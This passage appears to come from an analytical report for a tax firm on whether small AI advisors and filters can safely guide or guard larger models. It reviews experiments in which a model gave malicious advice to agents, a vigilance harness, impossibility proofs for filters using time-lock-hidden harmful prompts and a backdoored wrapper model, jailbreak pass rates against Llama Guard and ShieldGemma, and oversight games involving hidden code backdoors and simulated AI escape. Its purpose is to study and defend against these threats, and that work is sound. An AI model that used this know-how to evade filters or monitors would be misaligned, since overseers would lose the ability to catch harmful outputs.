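|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | 79.2 | 29.2 | 83.3 |
| Online Commerce | 10 | 67.8 | 21.7 | 91.7 |
| Code Merging | 10 | 66.7 | 40.8 | 98.3 |
| Average of the three | 24 | 71.2 | 30.6 | 91.1 |

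Malicious advice lowered the average by 40.6 points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. In Online Commerce, the misled agents did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time.

Misleading advice lowered the scores of all six models, by amounts ranging from 27.8 points for Gemini to 48.3 for DeepSeek. The effect on a single model could vary widely between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fell by only 10 points in Code Merging, the smallest drop of all, but from 75% to zero in Web Navigation, where three of the four cases account for the whole drop. Claude also gained the least from benevolent advice, 3.3 points on average, and did worse with it than without it in Online Commerce.

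Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill and vigilance are largely separate. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the correlation between the score without advice and the score under malicious advice was 0.28, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). But this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only 18 pairs the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. The six models also had similar average skill, from 67% to 74%, so the study could hardly show whether a much stronger receiver would be more vigilant. It does show that a good score without advice does not guarantee a good score under malicious advice.

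For the firm, the study's main limitation is that its advisor, GPT-5, is a large model that was given the right answer. The study therefore measures how vulnerable the receivers are, not how well a small model can steer them. A small advisor that did not know the right answer might argue for it by accident when trying to mislead. Its honest advice would also add less than 19.9 points, because some of it would be wrong.

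### Knowing that advice is bad and following it anyway

To test whether the agents followed bad advice because they could not tell it was bad, Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (directly against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and benevolent ones +0.54, and every model rated the malicious ones clearly lower.

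Robinson and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust, which they suspect comes from training that rewards models for satisfying users. The ratings support a more modest conclusion, that the models often had the judgement they needed but did not apply it unless asked. Some bad actions could still have received good ratings, even with an average below zero. In Web Navigation, the models rated even the right steps at +0.05 on average, perhaps because every option looked dangerous.

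The proposed remedy, a "vigilance harness", makes the receiver use its judgement before it acts. At each step, the harness sends the receiver's model three separate queries.

1. The first extracts the recommended action from the advice.
2. The second rates that action, *v*, without seeing the advice.
3. The third chooses an action with no advice and no rating.

A short program then updates λ, its estimate between 0 and 1 of how far the advisor is on the receiver's side. It first applies Bayes' rule,

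*P* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)],

and then moves part of the way towards the result:

new λ = λ + 0.5 · |*v*| · (*P* − λ).

If the advice differs from the receiver's own choice, the program follows it only when λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the receiver is right without advice. This comparison makes sense if a benevolent advisor is nearly always right, because λ is then roughly the chance that the advice is correct.

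Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a plain warning in the agent's prompt. The warning said that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct.

| Protection | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 91.1 |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7 | 75.5 |
| Harness | 66.9 | 73.9 |
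| No advice at all | 71.2 | 71.2 |

With the harness, the agents perform almost as if they had received no advice. It restores 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, twice as many as the warning does, but it also removes 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from good advice. The warning removes 15.6 of those points.

The formula explains much of this. Robinson and colleagues start λ at 0.5, so after one decision it equals 0.5 + 0.25 · *v* · |*v*|, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Online Commerce and Code Merging each involve only one decision, so a receiver that is right 70% of the time without advice will follow the advice only if it rates the action above about 0.89. A rating of +0.54, the average for good advice, raises λ to only 0.57.

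Results with other values of τ fit this reading. At τ = 0.2, the program must always follow the advice in these two tasks, and the agents solved none of them with malicious advice and all of them with benevolent advice. At τ = 0.8, it can never follow the advice, and the scores stayed close to those without advice. At τ = 0.5, it follows the advice whenever the rating is positive, and the agents solved 57% of these tasks with malicious advice, 97% with benevolent advice and 67% without advice.

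Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the receiver's actual ability, but for single decisions 0.5 looks like the better choice. It kept the whole benefit of good advice and limited the loss from bad advice to about 11 points. These figures cover only 20 cases, and choosing a setting after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. The same setting failed in Web Navigation, where agents with benevolent advice reached a safe download only 33% of the time because the models rated many good steps poorly.

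The harness is therefore only as reliable as the receiver's ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that Robinson and colleagues used as an additional test, the models rated bad moves less accurately, and the plain warning protected them better than the harness did. The same could happen with the firm's difficult returns. If the receiver wrongly believes that a deduction applies to foreign income, it will rate a correct note poorly and a wrong one well. A check that relies on the receiver's judgement may reject advice when that judgement is mistaken, which is when advice is most useful.

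In many cases, though, a model can recognise a good answer that it failed to choose, as the agents at τ = 0.5 did in about 30% of the single-decision tasks. The firm could try the same arrangement, which would take three queries per return instead of one. It would ask the receiver for its own verdict, then remove the note and ask for a rating of the treatment the note recommends. Disagreements could go to a human reviewer instead of a formula.

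### How much bad advice makes trust unprofitable

The averages also allow a rough estimate of when a receiver without protection should have an advisor at all. Suppose a share *p* of the advice is malicious and the rest benevolent. Advice raises the average score if

19.9 · (1 − *p*) > 40.6 · *p*,

which holds when *p* is below 19.9/(19.9 + 40.6), or about 33%. If more than a third of the advice is malicious, the receiver does better without it.

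This calculation assumes that every advisor has the right answer and either gives it or argues against it. It also assumes that the receiver responds to each piece of advice as it did in the experiment, where it received only one kind. An advisor that doesn't have the right answer violates the first assumption, and its notes, right or wrong, may be less persuasive than GPT-5's.

The threshold depends heavily on the task. From the same results, it is about 8% for Web Navigation, 34% for Online Commerce and 55% for Code Merging. The overall average weights each task equally, even though Web Navigation has only four cases and the other tasks have ten each. If every case counts equally, the threshold rises to 38%.

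The harm done by each loss matters at least as much. The formula gives equal weight to a task lost to bad advice and a task gained from good advice. If each loss does five times as much harm as each gain does good, which is not extreme for a virus or a false tax claim, the threshold falls to 9%.

By the same arithmetic, the harness with τ set to the receiver's ability is the best option on the overall averages only when between about 32% and 39% of the advice is malicious. Below that range, trusting the advice without protection scores higher, and above it, using no advice scores higher. The plain warning is never the best option. For single decisions with τ = 0.5, advice still helps until about 73% of it is malicious, which suggests that the firm would gain more from tuning the check than from deciding whether to have one. These boundaries are all imprecise because there are so few cases.

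The firm does not know *p* either. It can use past returns to estimate how often an ignorant advisor is wrong, but an attacker who has corrupted the advisor can choose which returns to spoil. If the attacker spoils 1% of returns, those might all be among the most expensive cases.

### A proven price for trust

Computer scientists study a simplified version of this dilemma called algorithms with predictions. They ask how much a program can gain from a correct forecast while limiting the damage from a wrong one. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how long the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is $1 a day for a season shorter than 100 days and $100 for a longer one.

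Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on the hundredth. If the skiing lasts that long, the total is $199, while buying on the first day would have cost $100. The skier therefore never pays more than twice the lowest possible amount. No other fixed purchase day gives a better guarantee.

Now an advisor predicts whether the season will last at least 100 days. The skier chooses a number *L* between 0 and 1, where a smaller *L* means more trust. The skier buys on day 100*L* if the forecast is for a long season, and waits until day 100/*L* if it is for a short one. The cost is then at most 1 + *L* times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/*L* times the lowest possible cost even if it is wrong. With *L* = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3 times the lowest possible cost.

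| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (right) | 100 days or more | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| Long (wrong) | Ends on day 50 | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| Short (right) | Under 100 days | Rent only | The same | 1 |
| Short (wrong) | 200 days or more | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

The wrong forecasts in the table are the worst ones for this plan, because the season ends, or the skier gives up waiting, just after the purchase. Compared with ignoring the advisor, the plan lowers the guaranteed limit from 2 to 1.5 if the forecast is right and raises it from 2 to 3 if the forecast is wrong. At *L* = 1, both limits are 2 and the forecast makes no difference. At *L* = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 for a right forecast and 11 for a wrong one.

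Every fixed plan involves this tradeoff. Suppose the skier buys on day 100*k* after a forecast of a long season. If the forecast is right, the skier pays about 1 + *k* times the best cost. If the season ends on the day of the purchase, the skier pays about 1 + 1/*k* times the best cost. Buying earlier lowers the first figure and raises the second.

The setting τ in the vigilance harness has a similar role to *L*, since a low τ also lets the receiver exploit good advice but exposes it to bad advice. The limits for the skier follow from known prices and a fixed rule, and they hold for every possible season. The harness has been scored on only 24 cases, and it relies on a language model's ratings, with no proven limit on how wrong those can be.

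The skier can also hedge by renting for a few more days, which postpones the expensive decision at a known price. A receiver often lacks such an option. If it has to allow or disallow a deduction, for example, it commits itself at once. The firm can create a hedge by paying for a human check before it files the return.

One of the firm's decisions is almost exactly the ski-rental problem. The firm could pay a specialist for each return with foreign income or buy software that checks all of them, and the advisor could forecast how many such returns will arrive. The guarantee would apply to that choice, but not to the advisor's opinion on whether a particular deduction is allowable.

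## Whether a weaker model can give a guarantee

To guarantee its tax answers as firmly as the skier's costs, the firm would need a bound on errors that holds even when a dishonest client rewords a return until it gets past the filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a low-compute filter outside a larger model cannot give such a bound for every model it might have to guard.

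### A filter on each side of the model

In their set-up, a prompt filter reads each request and either rejects it or passes it to the large model, which answers it. An output filter then reads both the request and the answer before anyone acts on the answer. The filter's builder may query the large model freely during training, but the filter never has access to the weights.

A filter that rejected everything would be perfectly safe, so the proofs require it to accept nearly all innocent requests. Ball and colleagues model these requests with a generator, a simple language model that writes the kind of prompt an honest user might send. The generator must be able to write many different prompts, because if there were only a few, the filter could keep a list of them and reject everything else.

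The main proof also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. In the ICLR version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues defend this assumption as a description of current practice. They note that Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than they expect GPT-5 or Gemini to have, and that a very large filter would add delay and cost.

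### Work that the filter has no time to do

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A sender can make one quickly, but anyone else needs about *t* computational steps to open it, where the sender chooses *t*. In the original version, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding computers doesn't help. The sender has a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to *n*. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut without the primes, but decades of experience with this arithmetic support that assumption.

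It follows that a text can have a meaning that takes *t* steps to work out. A model with enough time can find that meaning and act on it, but a filter that has to decide sooner cannot. Suppose a deduction on a tax return depends on who ultimately owns a company, and the company is owned through a chain of 500 other firms. If the model can trace all 500 links and the filter has time for only 20, the filter will miss a false link at number 300. The filter could still reject the return because the chain is suspiciously long. That kind of check would not work against the harmful prompts in the proof, because they resemble innocent ones in every respect that a fast filter can test.

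The theorem starts from any large model *M* and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It establishes that there is an altered model *M*′ and a source of harmful prompts with these properties:

1. The harmful prompts make *M*′ behave almost exactly as *M* would if it received a harmful request directly.
2. *M*′ behaves exactly like *M* on nearly all innocent prompts.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones much better than by guessing.

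Here ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle, and *t* is roughly the time the model can spend on each token. If the model could take a trillion steps and ε were 0.5, the theorem would rule out only filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. If ε were 0.9, it would rule out filters limited to well below 60 billion steps, about a sixteenth of what the model could take. The usual conjecture about repeated squaring would put ε close to 1. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the theorem concerns growth rates and omits constant factors.

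### Stronger filters and filters that edit

Other versions of the result cover more powerful filters but need extra conditions. Several cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers treat anything slower as impractical.

| What the small model does | Small models that fail | What the proof needs |
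|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Those much faster than the large model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Rejects prompts | All that run in polynomial time | A secret key shared by the attacker and the large model |
| Rejects prompts | All that run in polynomial time | A public key that belongs to the large model |
| Rejects answers | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the large model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that takes far longer to work out than the filter has |
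| Edits prompts | All that run in polynomial time | A watermark that survives the edits, and a shared secret key |

The result about answers seems the most discouraging because extra computation doesn't help the filter. But Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm together with the model, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular harm is undetectable. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

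The result about edits bears on advisors and correctors, which change text instead of rejecting it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a model's owner recognise the model's text. The proof shows that if a watermark can survive some class of edits, a harmful prompt can survive the same edits and still work. An advisor that adds a note leaves the client's own text in the prompt, so it probably gives weaker protection than a filter that rewrites the text.

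But no known watermark survives every possible edit. The firm could have a small model copy the figures from each return into a standard form, then send the receiver only the form. The theorem wouldn't cover such a drastic edit. However, the receiver would lose any details the form left out, and the client could still try to mislead the small model.

The formal theorem is about edits to prompts, so it doesn't directly cover a corrector. But a corrector that leaves good answers alone has to recognise the bad ones, so it has the same difficulty as an output filter. A corrector that rewrote every answer from scratch would avoid this difficulty, but it would lose the benefit of the larger model's ability.

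### Whether the firm's case meets the conditions

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can break the firm's actual receiver. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, a co-author of the paper, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that *M*′ is a newly built wrapper around *M*. They describe the opponent as a prompt-writer and a model that collaborate, while Ball and colleagues insist that the attack requires no collusion. The two descriptions are compatible because, in the main theorem, the user and the model share no secret, but somebody must have built the model to respond to the hidden prompts. For the firm, that would take a dishonest vendor or someone who had tampered with the training.

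Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it. That standard is fair for a regulator who must approve models from every vendor, but the firm could accept a weaker guarantee, such as one that holds only if its vendor is honest. The theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, but it gives the firm no way to obtain one.

Tests with more ordinary models show that small filters also fail in practice. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known attack prompts through each of two filters, Llama Guard 2 with 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 2 billion. About 34% got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When the same filter also checked the answers, 20% to 23% of the original attacks still got past Llama Guard, and 66% to 71% got past ShieldGemma. The answering models had been tuned to comply with harmful requests, and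 the counts include any answer that passed, harmful or not.

When the researchers disguised the prompts so that understanding them took extra computation, between 66% and 88% passed Llama Guard, as the theory predicts for filters that use less computation than the model. The evidence that a frontier model would understand and obey such prompts was only two examples with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both filters are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

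The main theorem limits the weaker party's number of computing steps, not its number of weights. An advisor with 7 billion weights that reasons for an hour might take more steps than a frontier model that answers in seconds, and the theorem would then not apply. Even then, the small model would need to know what to look for, and if the attacker and the receiver shared a secret key, no practical amount of reasoning would help.

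Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs at least as many resources as capability, along with access to the model's internals. This goes further than their main theorem, which rules out filters with far fewer resources than the model but not those with, say, half as many. The theorem also doesn't show that equal resources would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an equally powerful filter might also be open to deception. They add that if the owner had a filter they trusted and it could match the model, they could use the filter instead of the model.

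The paper applies the same dilemma to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. The theorems apply to a guard weaker than the agent, and a guard as capable as the agent seems to make the agent unnecessary. The second point is less convincing, because an owner might want one system to act and another, which cannot act, to judge.

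### A guarantee from declining to answer

A guarantee is easier to give if the checker may abstain. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a defence by Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) that looks for two candidate rules that fit all past cases but disagree about the new one. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that all the fitting rules share. If the correct rule is among the candidates, every answer it gives must be right, even on inputs an attacker chose.

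The drawback is the number of cases the checker leaves undecided. According to the lecture notes, the defence rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, but their short proof seems to need a narrower set of candidate rules than they state. Suppose the right decision on every past return was "allow", and the candidates include both "allow everything" and, for each possible return, "allow everything except this one". For any new return, two rules fit the past decisions but disagree about the new one, so the checker always abstains. For a narrow question with a few plausible rules, the firm might still find the method useful and send the undecided returns to a reviewer.

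### A harm floor in theory and in measurements

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, try to extend the argument to filters that may query the large model only *q* times per prompt. They observe that training usually makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible, because multiplying a positive probability by another positive number cannot give zero. They then claim that for every *q* there is a positive harm floor, a rate of harmful answers below which no such filter can go.

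The claim can't be right as stated, because a filter that always refuses produces no harmful answers and needs no queries. The stated conditions allow this filter, but Ball and colleagues exclude it by requiring the filter to accept innocent prompts. The theorem on computational hardness adopts their approach and has only a sketch of a proof. Another theorem gives a floor on the failure rate proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful cases and *m* is the number of queries, so the floor shrinks towards zero as the queries increase. A worst-case guarantee also doesn't need a failure rate of exactly zero.

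However, the measurements are new. Dutt and colleagues tested filters that draw several answers and mostly pick one that looks safe by a simple score. These are the shares of answers labelled harmful with the most successful type.

| Receiver | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

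The rates nearly stop falling after 16 queries, but limited computation probably isn't the reason. If every prompt had a 24% chance of a harmful answer, 16 tries would almost always include a harmless one. The remaining failures must come from prompts to which nearly every answer counts as harmful, or from a score that ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. Trying again doesn't help in either case, but refusing to answer would.

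The filters' risk scores and the final labels both rely largely on keywords, with no human judges, so even the size of the remaining problem is uncertain. Dutt and colleagues caution against treating their figures as definitive lower bounds. The paper therefore restates the theoretical result more than it strengthens it, and adds modest evidence that drawing more answers has diminishing returns.

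### How much testing can establish

Without a proof, the firm can still test the whole system from outside. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

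Someone also has to know the right answer in every trial. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per return, 300,000 returns take 75,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's work. Rewording 1,000 returns 300 times each would not avoid this work, because versions of the same return are not independent trials.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a rate of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. These rates can't be compared directly with a rate per tax return, but they show how low a failure rate people demand when failures are catastrophic. An API customer can support such a figure only by counting failures, while an aircraft engineer can also draw on knowledge of the parts.

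If a new tax law or a new group of clients changes the mix of returns, the firm no longer knows whether the bound holds. After the provider updates the receiver, the old trials no longer describe the system in use. At 1,000 returns a day, collecting 300,000 returns takes ten months, longer than the six months' notice OpenAI gives before retiring a model.

Random tests also give little assurance about inputs that someone has searched for. If one return in a million breaks the system, 300,000 random trials have a 74% chance of missing every such return. A client who finds one can submit it every year. The altered model in Ball and colleagues' proof is even harder to detect, because it behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts and would almost certainly pass the firm's test.

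### What the gap in ability does to oversight

The proofs compare computing budgets, but a small model may also lack skill. Engels and colleagues measured how skill affects oversight in games between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and a Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

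1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points below the Houdini's gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these skills with general ability, which they measured using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. For each role, they fitted a line that is flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises with general ability, and flattens when further ability no longer helps. A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore mean a large difference in skill in one game and a small one in another.

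The abstract gives success rates for nested oversight at a gap of 400 points in general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | 51.7% |
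| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Every step in the chain has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success have a 51% chance of all succeeding. The 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than guessing if the judge is choosing between two sides.

These rates come from the fitted lines, not from games between models exactly 400 points apart. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure probably depends on extending the lines to models stronger than any tested. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at disguising one. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability hardly helped the Houdini. The outcome depends heavily on the task,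 and a designer can choose tasks that favour the overseer.

Even a stronger overseer would fall well short of a guarantee. By the Elo formula, a Guard rated 400 points above its opponent still loses one game in eleven. To lose only one game in 100,000, it would need a lead of about 2,000 points.

None of these figures estimates how often advice to the firm's receiver would work, because a Houdini is trying to defeat the Guard, while a cooperative receiver is trying to get the return right. The Guard usually does worse as the Houdini improves, but a stronger receiver may notice an error in the note. For a cooperative receiver, a wider gap mainly means that the advisor has less to contribute, as in the Kalamang translations. The receiver isn't searching for notes that will fail, though wrong notes can still do damage if it isn't vigilant.

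The firm may still have an opponent among its clients. A client can use a frontier model to write a misleading return, and a small filter that reads it then faces a far more capable adversary, even if the receiver has good intentions.

### Why a better average is not a guarantee

Average accuracy weights *b(x)*, the probability of a right answer with the small model attached, by how often each input occurs, *P(x)*:

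average = Σ *P(x)* · *b(x)*.

A benchmark fixes *P* before anyone measures *b*. An attacker studies *b* first, then chooses a *P* that puts all the weight on the input where *b* is lowest. A worst-case guarantee must therefore cover the average of *b* under every possible *P*, but a benchmark measures that average under only one.

The impossibility results are compatible with the measured gains from advisors. A small model could improve the answer to every return that honest clients send and still miss one that an attacker constructed. The gains also don't weaken the proofs, because an improvement from 71% to 77% does not limit the failure rate for any particular return.

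Suppose a filter stops 99% of false deductions. If honest clients make 1,000 such mistakes a year, only 10 get through, which could easily make the filter worth using. But a dishonest client can keep rewording the same deduction. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, the client has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. A filter that stops 99.9% only raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance to about 3,000, which a language model can easily write.

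The firm can get more protection by limiting attempts. If it allows three versions of a return and then sends the case to a reviewer, the client's chance of getting past the 99% filter is about 3%. This still assumes the client cannot practise elsewhere on a copy of the filter.

A plain program can enforce a stricter limit on some losses. It could add up the deductions in the final filing and hold back every return that claims more than $10,000 until a person has checked it. At a tax rate of 25%, false deductions on an unchecked return could then reduce the tax by at most $2,500, whichever models wrote the answer and however the client worded the documents. The limit would still hold after an update to the receiver, because it depends only on addition. It would not make the answers correct, and a client could still get a false deduction of $9,000 through.
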